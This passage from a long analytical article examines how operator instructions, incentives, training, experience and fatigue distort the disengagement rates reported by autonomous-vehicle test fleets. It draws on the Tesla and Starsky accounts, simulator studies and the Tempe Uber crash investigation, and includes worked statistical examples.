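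The late rule also spread beyond the team it was meant for. Drivers in other roles felt they had to let risky situations continue if they wanted to keep their jobs. Bernal said that nobody told the drivers outright to break the law for data, but that managers strongly implied it. An auditor who read only Tesla's written instructions might therefore have concluded that only one team had a high threshold, when in practice several did.

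These accounts come from a few people, most of them anonymous, and don't include intervention rates. Outsiders can't supply the rates because Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, refuses to share the company's internal disengagement data (Fortune, 2025).

Some later evidence comes from a lawsuit reported in July 2026. Javier Medrano, who had managed Tesla's test operators in Houston, was suing the company for wrongful dismissal. According to The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston*, these operators belonged to the Rodeo team and intervened only at the last possible moment. Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing* covers the same complaint without mentioning Rodeo, so it is uncertain whether operators in Houston were told to intervene that late. Medrano's allegations are unproven.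 Tesla did not respond to Electrek's request for comment and, according to The Next Web, had not commented on them publicly.

The lawsuit is more informative about how operators get feedback. Medrano's duties included auditing driving videos and riding along with operators every week, according to CleanTechnica's *Fired Tesla Robotaxi Supervisor Files Suit In Houston* (2026). Company policy allegedly allowed at most 15 operators per supervisor, but Medrano ended up with 38. If so, each operator would have had less than half as much of the supervisor's attention as in a group of 15. Operators who rarely hear whether they took over too early or too late may drift towards their own preferences, and this change wouldn't appear in any policy document.

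Feedback is hard to audit because most of it is spoken. If supervisors keep notes on the clips they review, an analyst can count their criticisms of early takeovers and of late ones. If nearly all the criticism concerns early takeovers, the fleet's threshold is probably rising, whatever the manual recommends. The notes won't include remarks like the Tesla trainer's "perfect", so it helps to ask a few operators separately which takeovers their supervisor praised.

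Operators also make their own exceptions. One driver in the Chinese study sometimes held off taking over on an empty road to see what the car would do, and admitted that this was against the rules. Others took over because the car's clumsy driving embarrassed them in front of other road users. These exceptions may cancel out across a large fleet, but they could easily affect the intervention rate in a trial with three or four operators.

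### Pay, appraisal and blame

The companies in the Chinese study commonly appraised drivers on mileage, working hours and accident rate, and treated accidents as the most important. Eight of the 26 drivers said that an accident could lead to punishment or even dismissal. The number of takeovers isn't among these criteria, but the criteria can still affect it. A driver who might lose the job over one crash has a good reason to brake early. Mileage could discourage takeovers if the company counts only autonomous miles. Twenty-three of the drivers worked with systems that switched off once the driver took control, so each takeover would then reduce their credited distance.

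Rules about blame can also make drivers either more or less likely to take over. Some companies reduced the driver's responsibility for a crash in autonomous mode, provided the driver had been paying attention. In principle, that rewards a driver for not taking over when a crash looks unavoidable. One driver said that drivers may be blamed either way, for causing the crash if they take over just before it or for failing to do their job if they don't. Several drivers told the researchers that they would take over even if it couldn't prevent the crash, but that is easy to say in an interview, and one of them admitted to not knowing what colleagues would do.

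Traffic law also gave the drivers a reason to take over whenever the car was about to break a traffic rule, even with nobody nearby. They were legally responsible for the automated system's violations and lost points on their own licences. One company paid drivers some compensation, but it couldn't restore the points. In a city full of enforcement cameras, this incentive alone could raise the intervention rate.

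It helps to ask what happened to the last few operators who had a crash, and to those who took over most often, because an appraisal form won't reveal much about when operators are expected to take over. If the operators who took over most often got fewer shifts, the others will have noticed that.

### Putting the metric on display

Operators can also raise their thresholds without being told to, if they know which number their employer wants to see. Starsky Robotics, a self-driving truck developer, described such a case of its own on HackerNoon. Early in the company's development, a large status board showed various measurements of the system, with miles per disengagement displayed most prominently. Management made clear that this number mattered to investors, and it began to improve.

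After a few weeks of improvement, the chief technology officer went out with the truck and found that it still had problems. The safety driver had stopped disengaging as long as the truck did not endanger other traffic, and thought this was doing the company a favour.

Starsky gives no figures and describes only one driver, but the account is more believable because companies rarely publish stories like this about themselves. The driver's new rule also wasn't reckless, since the driver let the truck drive poorly only on an empty road and still took over to protect other people. But the engineers needed the skipped takeovers to learn what to fix.

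Starsky afterwards came to prefer direct measurements, such as how well the truck stays in the centre of its lane. A driver can't improve that figure by choosing not to take over when the truck drifts. Starsky still saw some use for miles per disengagement in comparing software versions under similar conditions.

Public scoreboards can have a similar influence. Fortune describes a volunteer project in which Tesla owners record problems with their cars' driver assistance software, and the top contributors receive weekly recognition. Musk has cited the project's results as proof of progress. The recognition presumably encourages people to contribute more records, whereas Starsky's board encouraged its driver to produce fewer. The two numbers would therefore be hard to compare even for the same vehicle.

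A displayed intervention rate doesn't show why it changed. An analyst can ask when the display went up, whether operators could see it, and whether managers or investors set a target. If the rate began to improve within weeks of any of these changes, someone should ride along with the operators before crediting the software.

### The arguments for late and early takeovers

Some engineers argue for late takeovers. A former Autopilot engineer told Business Insider that when drivers intervene too early, the team never sees the moment that would explain the car's decision. Another former Tesla engineer compared an early takeover to a parent never letting go of a child's bicycle. The Chinese company that wanted less sensitive drivers had the same reason. The cyclist example gives this argument some support, because only the run in which operator C did nothing showed that the car would brake by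 itself at 10 metres.

Managers who are accountable for crashes tend to argue for early takeovers, as the Chinese driver's manager did to protect the car and the person in it. Braga argues for them on behalf of the public, which never agreed to take part in the experiment. Waiting leaves an operator less space and time to act if the car does nothing, and a hurried takeover can go wrong. In an earlier incident, an Uber safety driver hit a parked car after taking control to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the test car's lane.

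Engineers have other ways to find out what the car would have done, which weakens their argument. Aurora builds virtual tests from its reactionary disengagements, and Waymo simulated the seconds after each disengagement in its Phoenix data. Simulations depend on guesses about how other people would have reacted, so they don't replace every late takeover, but they put no one at risk. Engineers can also stage the most dangerous encounters on a closed track, although these will be less varied than those on real streets.

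The Starsky case also suggests that having operators wait longer before taking over, in the hope of learning more, can leave engineers with less information unless the company also searches its recordings for bad driving that didn't lead to a takeover.

A company can fairly compare two of its own tests under either policy, as long as the same policy applies to both. But a company that asks for late takeovers to collect data should not present the resulting rate next to a competitor's as a sign of a better car.

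### Signs that the instructions changed

Companies don't always announce a new instruction, and operators may not remember the date. The takeover data can still show traces of it.

A jump in the rate without a software change is the simplest sign. To see whether a jump is larger than chance would produce, take the takeover counts $K_1$ and $K_2$ from two periods of equal mileage and calculate

$$z = \frac{K_1-K_2}{\sqrt{K_1+K_2}}.$$

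A fall from 74 takeovers to 50 gives $z = 24/\sqrt{124} \approx 2.2$. If nothing had changed and takeovers were independent, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time. But takeovers often cluster, for example when the same roadworks cause trouble five days in a row, so it is also useful to compare the fall with ordinary week-to-week variation. Any changes in routes or weather need checking too.

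Splitting the count by operator also helps. A new instruction should change the counts of most operators who received it, and at about the same time. If one operator accounts for the whole change, the cause is more likely to be specific to that operator.

New software and new instructions often arrive together. The Chinese drivers said engineers usually gave them a rough idea of what to expect from each version, and a warning about a particular weakness can easily make operators more cautious. A company can separate the effects of the software and the instructions by introducing them a couple of weeks apart, or by giving the new instructions to half of the operators first.

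Later takeovers are a more direct sign, because they show up in the timing as well as in the count. Suppose a test car follows another car at 13 metres per second, 30 metres behind. The car in front brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and the test car fails to respond. The longer the operator waits, the faster the gap closes. The last column assumes that the operator then brakes at 6 metres per second squared:

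| Takeover after | Gap | Closing speed | Space left after stopping |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 second | 28 m | 4 m/s | 24 m |
| 2 seconds | 22 m | 8 m/s | 11 m |
| 3 seconds | 12 m | 12 m/s | None (collision) |

If the typical closing speed at takeover rises from 4 to 8 metres per second in situations like this one, operators are waiting about a second longer. The comparison has to be between similar situations because, behind a cyclist riding at a steady speed, the closing speed stays constant while the operator waits and only the gap shrinks. A rising threshold also removes the mildest encounters from the log, so the average takeover would look more urgent even if the remaining ones came no later. Tired or more trusting operators may wait longer too, so the timing shows that the threshold or the reaction time changed, but not why. A shift that starts on the same day across a whole fleet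 suggests that operators were given a new instruction.

The mix of reasons for takeovers can help distinguish a change in operators' thresholds from an improvement in the car. In the worked example, raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 increases the share of necessary takeovers from 11% to 45%. If the car improves so that half of the dangerous encounters become harmless, the share falls to 6%. If harmless and dangerous encounters decrease by the same proportion, the share stays at 11%. So a lower intervention rate with a much higher share of necessary takeovers suggests that operators have become more tolerant.

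A company can use this sign only if it records different reasons for takeovers separately, as Uber did. BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* describes a week in March 2017 when Uber's cars drove 449 autonomous miles on one Arizona route without a "critical" intervention, a category that included takeovers to prevent a likely collision. They averaged 7 miles between "bad experiences" that might make a passenger uncomfortable, and 1.3 miles between interventions of any kind, or roughly 345 interventions in total. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted by Stanford CIS, said of one week of Uber's figures that safety drivers seemed to intervene regularly out of caution.

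Caution may not explain all 345 disengagements. Uber said that its disengagements could include cases where the car handed back control near the end of a trip. The cars made 128 passenger trips that week, up from 81 the week before. If each of the 128 ended with a handover, these would account for more than a third of the disengagements. A change in the number of trips could therefore alter the overall rate without any change in the car or the operators' thresholds.

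Stated reasons also depend on who fills in the form. If managers complain about takeovers for discomfort, operators may take over just as often but start writing "safety" as the reason. The recorded share of serious takeovers would then rise without any change in the threshold. To rule this out, a company can mix video clips from before and after the suspected change and have reviewers assign reasons without knowing the dates.

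## Checking how operators were trained and how experienced they were

Two operators who follow the same instructions can still take over at different moments because one knows the machine better. In a controlled simulator study, novices stepped in earlier than experienced people, so a fleet staffed by novices might have a higher intervention rate with the same machine. But training also affects how well operators recognise danger and how fast they react, so an analyst can't predict which of two fleets will have more takeovers just from knowing which is better trained.

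### Novices and experts watching the same robot

In the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues, 27 staff and PhD students from Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, all watched the same recorded runs. They could help the robot once in each run by placing a waypoint. In each of four tunnels, the aim was to cover as much ground as possible within a time limit, and the robot eventually reached a problem that the researchers had planned, such as a dead end.

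Eleven participants were novices, eleven knew something about robotics or AI but had never used this simulator, and five were experienced. The novices intervened significantly earlier than both other groups (for expertise, F(2,96) = 5.35, p = 0.006). If the researchers measured time in seconds, their sums of squares imply that novices intervened roughly 70 seconds before everyone else.

Because the recordings were identical, neither the robot nor the tunnel can explain this gap. Road data can rarely rule out such causes. A company may give its most experienced operators the newest software or the hardest routes, and any difference between operators then partly reflects the software or routes.

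The recordings don't show why the novices acted earlier, though. They may have had lower takeover thresholds, or they may have seen more risk in the same scene. Participants' comments suggest knowledge mattered. Novices mostly reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped moving. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes found a way out in that time.

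The p-value is probably too low because the analysis treated the 108 runs as independent, although each person contributed four. If someone who steps in early in one tunnel tends to do so in all of them, the study contains less evidence than 108 independent runs would. The tunnel had a larger effect on timing than expertise did. Partial eta squared, a measure of how much variation a factor explains once the other factors are set aside, was 0.31 for the tunnel and 0.10 for expertise. A change of route could therefore easily hide the effect of a change in the operators' experience.

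To test whether the interventions helped, the researchers continued the simulation from each waypoint and measured how much of the tunnel the robot explored. Robots helped by intermediate or experienced participants covered more ground than robots helped by novices or left alone. Novices' help made no significant difference compared with leaving the robot alone, and some of it made things worse. In the first tunnel, novices and intermediates sent the robot into the narrow passage where it had trouble. In the third, the robot explored more alone than with anyone's help. This ranking is less certain than the timing result, because the reported p-values below 0.001 for pairs of groups are hard to reconcile with an overall p-value of 0.036.

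Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence from 1 to 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced participants 6.8 and intermediates 4.2. (The published averages and spreads give an F statistic of about 9 rather than the reported 23.29, but the difference between groups remains significant.) So a manager can't find out which operators step in too soon by asking how confident they are in their takeovers.

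The result may not carry over to cars. Only five participants were experienced, and all the runs took place in a simulator. When participants waited too long, the robot lost some exploration time, whereas a safety driver who waits too long may hit someone. The limit of one intervention may also have encouraged experienced participants to save theirs for a serious problem. With unlimited interventions, they might have stepped in sooner and more often.

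### Do trained safety drivers show the same pattern?

An earlier robot study offers similar evidence. Lewis, Tastan and Sukthankar (2013), in *An Adjustable Autonomy Paradigm For Adapting To Expert-Novice Differences*, developed a method for adjusting robots' autonomy to the operator's skill when several robots carry objects together. According to Jiang and colleagues, novices in that study issued stop commands more often, while experts controlled the robots more decisively. But the method sorted people into skill groups partly by how often they gave commands, so some of this difference may come from the sorting. The operators were also steering the robots, so they may have stopped a robot to think about the next move rather than because they saw danger.

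The closest road data come from safety drivers supervising human trainees. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) studied 25 trainees who drove cars around Las Vegas by remote control for the company Vay, with a safety driver in each car. Over 14,292 km, the safety drivers made 183 interventions that the researchers attributed to trainees' mistakes. The three most common reasons were poor reactions to other road users or obstacles, leaving the lane, and braking too late for signs. Trainees with less than 200 km of experience accounted for 110 of these interventions in 4,133 km, and more experienced trainees for 35 in 10,159 km. The less experienced group's rate was almost eight times as high, at 2.66 interventions per 100 km compared with 0.34.

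The trainees take the place of the machine here, so the fall probably reflects mostly better driving. Some of it could also come from safety drivers relaxing with trainees they had come to know. Hans and Adamy sorted the interventions by the trainees' experience, not the safety drivers', and acknowledge that they can't tell whether each intervention was necessary. The group also shrank, from all 25 trainees in the first 200 km to 16 between 500 and 800 km. If the weaker trainees left early, the average would have improved even without any learning.

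Studies of ordinary drivers provide more evidence about reaction time. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* cites several experiments in which people with more experience of automated driving took control faster. In *Highly automated driving*, working memory was the best predictor of whether a driver avoided a collision during a takeover, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. These studies mainly cover takeovers that the car requests, where the driver doesn't have to decide whether to act. They show that experience can make people faster and more capable, but not that it makes them wait longer before taking over. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) found that drivers' responses varied more when they chose to take over than when they had to.

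Together, these studies only moderately support the idea that newcomers take over earlier. I would not use the tunnel result to correct a car company's intervention rate.

### What training programmes contain

Companies mostly describe their training by its length. *Putting Safety into Practice* (Urmson, 2019) reports that Aurora's operators took a six-week course and then trained every week. Waymo's drivers trained in classrooms and cars over several weeks and had to pass tests in both manual and automated driving, according to the public education site Let's Talk Self-Driving. Neither description includes a pass rate, which would show whether the course removes weak candidates. The marking scheme matters more for the takeover threshold, because if examiners fail trainees for missed takeovers but not for unneeded ones, the people who pass will tend to take over early.

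The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, has published a more detailed outline. AVSC (2019) recommends classroom teaching and manual driving practice, followed by a written exam and a driving test. Trainees then move to a closed track, where they first watch the car handle staged situations with known outcomes. After that, instructors introduce faults and situations the car can't handle, so the trainee has to intervene. Trainees who pass another written test and a track assessment continue under supervision on public roads, where instructors should never introduce faults.

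After initial training, AVSC recommends refreshers that repeat the fault drills, re-examination on the car's current hardware and software, and briefings at least once a day that cover any updates. Operators who have been away from testing for a long time may need partial or full retraining.

The outline doesn't specify how much risk an operator should accept, or a distance, time to collision or other number at which to take over. Its closest guidance is a recommendation to teach operators the system's limitations so that they can take control "prior to a potentially unsafe condition". This favours early takeovers but leaves operators to decide what is potentially unsafe. The outline also recommends that operators expect the car to fail and adjust their trust to what it can do. As the car improves, the first aim can favour earlier takeovers and the second later ones.

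In Britain, BSI's *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling* (2021) covers skills tests, refresher training and training records. It also lists "abort criteria" among the topics that operators should learn. These could include a takeover rule if the organisation running the trial writes one, so an analyst should ask to see the criteria. The guide is not a certification system and, as BSI notes, does not endorse particular courses.

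SAE International introduced certification in July 2026 with its *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026), which lets approved examiners certify a test driver's skill level. Certificates may eventually help analysts compare the competence of two fleets' drivers. But two drivers with the same certificate can still have different takeover thresholds, just as two licensed drivers can keep different distances from the car ahead.

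Some companies let operators decide when to take over, even after weeks of training. Waymo (2022) wrote that its specialists in San Francisco could take over "when they felt appropriate". Vay's rule was more specific. Its remote drivers announced what they were about to do, and the safety driver took over if the remote driver departed from that plan, broke a traffic rule or created a potentially unsafe situation. A reviewer can check the first two conditions on a recording, but the third depends on the safety driver's threshold.

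### Why better training can move the rate either way

Fault drills probably lower the threshold, because faults are much more common on the training track than on the road. Signal detection theory gives the threshold that an ideal operator would choose in each place. If an unneeded takeover costs $c_F$ and a missed one costs $c_M$, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

$$\theta^* = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\left(\frac{N_0\,c_F}{N_1\,c_M}\right),$$

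where $N_0$ and $N_1$ are again the numbers of harmless and dangerous encounters. Suppose a missed danger is 100 times as bad as an unneeded takeover. With the 990 harmless and 10 dangerous encounters of the earlier worked example and a sensitivity of 2.5, the best threshold is 1.25. In a drill where half the runs contain a fault, it falls to −0.59, and the operator should take over even in most of the harmless runs. Operators know that the road is different from the track, but someone fresh from a week of drills may still expect more faults than the road will produce.

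Watching the car handle staged situations has the opposite effect on the count. Operators learn which odd-looking manoeuvres are harmless, so these look less alarming and their sensitivity improves. The table applies both effects to the worked example, with invented shifts of half a standard deviation:

| Effect of training | Takeovers | Miles per takeover | Missed dangers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (threshold 1.5, sensitivity 2.5) | 74.5 | 134 | 1.6 |
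| Harmless encounters look less alarming | 30.9 | 323 | 1.6 |
| The threshold falls to 1.0 | 166.4 | 60 | 0.7 |
| Both | 75.5 | 132 | 0.7 |

With both effects combined, the operator misses less than half as many dangers, but the intervention rate hardly changes. A manager who judged the training course by that rate would conclude that it had no effect.

Faster reactions can also increase the number of takeovers, because a quick operator sometimes brakes just before the car would have, as operator B did behind the cyclist. Training that cuts reaction time by half a second could therefore raise the takeover count while making the test safer.

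### Separating new operators from new software

The simplest check is to tabulate takeovers and miles by the operator's tenure. In this invented example, a company releases better software in April, just as a large group of new operators starts work:

| Operators | March miles | March takeovers | April miles | April takeovers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Experienced | 9,200 | 46 | 5,000 | 20 |
| New | 800 | 10 | 5,000 | 50 |
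| All | 10,000 | 56 | 10,000 | 70 |

With the new software, experienced operators improved from 200 miles per takeover in March to 250 in April, and new operators improved from 80 to 100. The software looks worse in the fleet's overall figure, which fell from 179 to 143 only because new operators drove half the miles in April, up from 8% in March. Applying April's rates to March's mix of operators removes this effect. Over 10,000 miles, that gives 9,200/250 + 800/100 = 44.8 takeovers, or 223 miles per takeover, a quarter better than in March.

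Takeover rates from small groups of operators should be interpreted cautiously. For example, ten takeovers in 800 miles are compatible with a true rate of about 43 to 167 miles per takeover, even if the takeovers are independent.

Tenure at one company is also an imperfect measure of experience. The intermediate participants in the tunnel study had never used the simulator, yet they intervened later than the novices. A new hire from a rival company may also behave more like a veteran than a beginner. It helps to record both total hours supervising any automated vehicle and hours with the current one, because operators also grow to trust a particular car as they spend time with it.

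Analysts can use hiring dates to decide where to look for changes in the intervention rate. Waymo was hiring as many as 24 safety drivers a week in 2017, and a new training team had to revamp a programme with numerous deficiencies, according to TD Magazine (2023). In a fleet growing this fast, average tenure and training content can change within months. When a new group starts, an analyst can compare the existing operators' intervention rate before and after that date. If their rate stays flat while the fleet's rate drops, the newcomers are the likely cause. If their rate changes as well, the software, the route or the instructions may have changed.

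The effects of refresher courses are harder to separate from those of software updates because companies often have good reason to schedule the two together. A company that follows the advice to re-examine operators on each new configuration will change the car and its operators at almost the same time. Comparing intervention rates on the same route before and after removes differences between streets, but it doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the software.

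As with new instructions, the company can stagger the refresher if all operators can already work safely with the new version. Suppose everyone drives the same route and averages 130 miles per takeover in April. New software arrives in May, when half the operators take the refresher and the other half wait until June. In May the first group averages 160 miles per takeover and the second 150. The second group's improvement reflects the software and anything else that changed on the route, so the refresher accounts for only the increase from 150 to 160, or about 7%. Distinguishing an effect that small from chance would take at least 1,900 takeovers, or nearly 300,000 miles of driving, in each group.

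## Checking for fatigue and long shifts

An operator's takeover threshold can also change within a single shift. Watching a car that rarely makes mistakes is monotonous, and people watching for rare events usually detect fewer of them and react more slowly over time. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. A less attentive operator often takes over less, so a car can seem to improve between lunch and the end of the shift even though its software hasn't changed. For the same reason, a fleet whose operators work four hours without a break may report a lower intervention rate than one whose operators take hourly breaks.

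### How quickly attention fades

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces laboratory research on the problem to 1948, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like dial for irregular movements of the hand. He found a robust decline in performance after the first half hour. A telephone call or a half-hour break reduced or removed it. Urging people to pay attention had no effect, so a manager's reminder to stay alert probably won't help much.

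Operators can become fatigued without being short of sleep. *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021) used monotony alone to tire 20 people in a Ford driving simulator. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected signs of fatigue within 15 minutes if participants had nothing else to do.

### Lost sensitivity, a higher threshold or a wandering mind

Researchers have disagreed since the 1960s about what changes during a long watch. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people saw a flash every 3.5 seconds and had to report the slightly brighter ones. Their sensitivity held steady, and the experimenters concluded that they had become more reluctant to report flashes they were unsure about. Another pair of researchers asked people to spot brief pauses in a moving clock hand and found that sensitivity fell. Some early investigators suggested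 that the pace of events explains the difference. In their view, people mainly become more reluctant to report when events are slow, and loss of sensitivity matters more when events are fast. If so, the main change in operators on quiet roads would be a higher takeover threshold.

More recent work has strengthened the case for reluctance. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites the argument that people respond less because of motivation and effort, while their ability to tell signals apart may stay the same.

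People may also look away or daydream for a while, and during that time they produce neither hits nor false alarms. Klein and Feltmate point out that when results are averaged over a whole watch, these lapses are hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

These explanations have very different effects on a takeover count. The table applies each of them to the earlier worked example, with 10,000 miles all driven late in shifts. The sizes of the changes are invented so that each one leads to the same number of missed dangers:

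| State of the operator | Takeovers | Miles per takeover | Missed dangers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fresh (threshold 1.5, sensitivity 2.5) | 74.5 | 134 | 1.6 |
| The threshold rises to 2.0 | 29.4 | 340 | 3.1 |
| The operator isn't attending in 18% of encounters | 61.1 | 164 | 3.1 |
| Sensitivity falls to 1.5 | 164.0 | 61 | 3.1 |

In the last row, harmless encounters look half a standard deviation more alarming and dangerous ones half a standard deviation less alarming. The tired operator misses about twice as many dangers in all three cases, but the published rate could more than double, improve by a fifth or fall by half. A flat rate through the shift therefore doesn't prove that operators stayed alert, because the effects of a higher threshold and lower sensitivity can cancel out.

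### Simulated drives with automation

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether the laboratory findings apply to automated driving. Their participants watched the road for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and their reactions slowed. They also rated the task demanding and stressful.

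The same team then tested 60 licensed drivers, as the trade magazine Auto Dealer Today reported in *Study* (2019). The simulated car drove itself along a straight, foggy road at 60 mph, past other cars waiting at junctions. About 5% of these cars stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane, and participants had to press a button when they saw one. Half the participants passed a waiting car every two seconds and the rest every four seconds. Each car was visible for a third of a second.

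Between the first and last ten minutes, detection fell by 6% in the easiest condition and by 20% in the hardest, although the difference between conditions was not statistically significant. Most of the decline came between the first ten minutes and the second. False alarms fell too, so participants were pressing the button less often even though the road stayed just as dangerous. If those presses had been takeovers, the car would have seemed to improve.

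Both sensitivity and willingness to respond declined. Time on task explained more of the variation in willingness (a partial eta squared of 0.17) than in sensitivity (0.06). But dangerous cars had been almost twice as common in the practice drive, so participants may have started out too willing to respond and then adjusted. A safety operator who has just finished a week of fault drills might do the same. The sensitivity result also has a weakness. About 11% of the false-alarm scores were zero, and Skinner and Giesbrecht warn that changes in sensitivity and willingness are hard to tell apart at that level.

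The team's two experiments also differ in a way that matters for intervention rates. In the 2018 study, false alarms stayed stable while detection fell. An operator who tired in this way would miss more dangers, but the intervention rate would barely change because most takeovers in the worked example are false alarms.

The size of these declines may not carry over to test fleets. The 60 drivers were mostly students, averaging about 20 years old, and they met a dangerous car roughly once a minute. A safety operator meets far fewer dangers, has longer to look at each one and can get hurt. The early start of the decline seems more likely to carry over, because it fits the 15 minutes the fatigue researchers expected.

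Feedback may slow the decline. In an 18-minute laboratory task described in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, the standardised fall in sensitivity was 0.40 for people who received feedback on their performance and 1.09 for a control group. The feedback group's reluctance to respond also increased less. Operators on the road rarely find out whether a takeover was necessary, but a supervisor could show them a few reviewed clips at each break.

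Operators may not notice their own decline. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes a Macquarie University study in which people "drove" about six kilometres in a simulator, with and without automation. With automation, participants rated their situational awareness higher but travelled further before reacting to hazards, both those they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicator on, and surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. The study compared automated with manual driving, so it doesn't show whether attention fades over a shift, but it does suggest that asking operators how alert they feel isn't enough.

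### Waymo's fatigue framework

Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues (2022), in *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, propose a system for preventing, monitoring and reducing fatigue among test drivers. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022) describes its five parts:

| Part | What happens | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Continued education | Operators learn to prevent, recognise and deal with fatigue | Nothing directly |
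| Awareness and reporting | Operators regularly rate their own fatigue in an online survey | How tired they feel |
| Real-time vigilance assessment | A monitoring system alerts the operator with a tone, seat vibration or flashing light, and can send live video to remote staff | Visible signs of fatigue |
| Supplemental engagement | Operators do small mental tasks, such as answering questions about the weather with a button on the steering wheel | Whether and how fast they respond |
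| Adaptive scheduling | Managers plan shifts and breaks to limit fatigue, and give tired operators other work | Hours worked and time since a break |

None of these parts measures the takeover threshold. A company could know that an operator is awake and looking at the road without knowing how much risk the operator will accept before braking. The survey relies on self-assessment, so it has the weakness that the Macquarie study found. Waymo does encourage honest answers, though, by not treating the survey as a performance measure.

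The mental tasks make sense if operators lose attention because they have too little to do. But in Greenlee and colleagues' second experiment, participants detected fewer hazards when cars appeared more often, which suggested to the researchers that watching had overloaded them. If so, extra questions could make things worse on a busy street, and a break would be the better remedy. Waymo assigns the tasks during monotonous driving, where that risk is probably smallest, and bases its approach on more than ten years of its own road testing.

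Supplemental engagement also includes a second alert after the car switches from automated to manual driving, in case a tired or distracted operator caused the switch by accident. A log may record these accidental switches as takeovers, so fatigue could raise the intervention rate by adding takeovers unrelated to perceived risk.

Adaptive scheduling can hide fatigue in the data. If managers take the most tired operators off the road after three hours, only the alert ones remain in the fourth hour. The fleet's average may then look steady through the shift even though most operators got worse. An analyst should compare each operator's late hours with their own early hours, and find out who stopped early.

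### The Tempe crash

The Uber crash in Tempe shows that an operator can stop supervising without being tired. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator was almost two and a half hours into a shift and had been driving for about 45 minutes. Investigators found no evidence of fatigue. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

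Cabin video showed the operator looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the phone was, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The longest downward glance lasted 26.5 seconds, enough for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile. It happened on the first lap of the route, on the stretch of road where the car later hit the pedestrian. In the three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times.

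The takeover record contains almost no sign of this, and until the crash, anyone who judged the drive by takeovers alone would have considered it a success. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later and soon switched the automation back on. The operator didn't take control again until 0.02 seconds before the impact, too late to steer away. Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond.

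The NTSB attributed the distraction to automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, typically because it seldom fails. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a reward for overall performance a few months earlier.

Uber had also removed the second operator from its cars in the autumn of 2017. Until then, that person had sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber gave both jobs to the driver, who recorded events on a tablet, and used the freed staff to run more cars. Investigators accepted that the tablet made note-taking simpler, but concluded that the change increased the demands on the remaining operator. A second person could have spotted the hazard and would have reminded the driver to watch the road.

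The company had cameras in the cabins but seldom reviewed the video, and usually did so only after a report of misconduct. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Because it checked so rarely, the true number of offenders may have been much higher. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

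When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a compulsory break after two hours. The earlier rules had allowed ten hours, with a break required only after 4.5. Each of these changes could affect the intervention rate, so Uber's figures from before and after the crash aren't comparable, even apart from the new software and lower test speed.

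The Chinese safety drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed reported no loss of attention, and their stints usually lasted less than an hour. Short stints probably help, but an hour is still long compared with the 20 minutes in which most of the decline occurred in the simulator. The researchers also cautioned that drivers may have held back criticism, and few people would volunteer that they had stopped watching the road. The Tempe operator told investigators of being occupied with the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction.

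### Plotting takeovers through the shift

An analyst can look for these effects by plotting takeovers per mile against hours since the start of the shift, time since the last break and time of day. Ten-minute intervals work best for time since a break, because hourly ones could hide a decline that is mostly over after 20 minutes. If a small trial has too few takeovers for ten-minute intervals, the analyst will need broader groups, for example the first 20 minutes after each break and all the time after that.

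Traffic also changes through a shift. The Tempe operator's previous shift started at 8 p.m. and ended in the early morning. Roads are usually much emptier by then, so takeovers would probably have become rarer even with a fresh operator. Staggered shifts can separate the effects of fatigue and traffic. If one crew starts at 9 a.m. and another at noon on the same route, between 1 and 2 p.m. the first crew is in its fifth hour and the second is in its second hour, in the same traffic. Swapping the start times every week evens out differences between the crews.

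With more data, a regression can make all the comparisons at once. Let $K_i$ be the number of takeovers in one block of driving and $m_i$ its length in miles. A common model for counts is

$$\ln E[K_i] = \ln m_i + a_{\text{operator}} + b_{\text{route}} + c_{\text{time of day}} + \beta_1 h_i + \beta_2 s_i,$$

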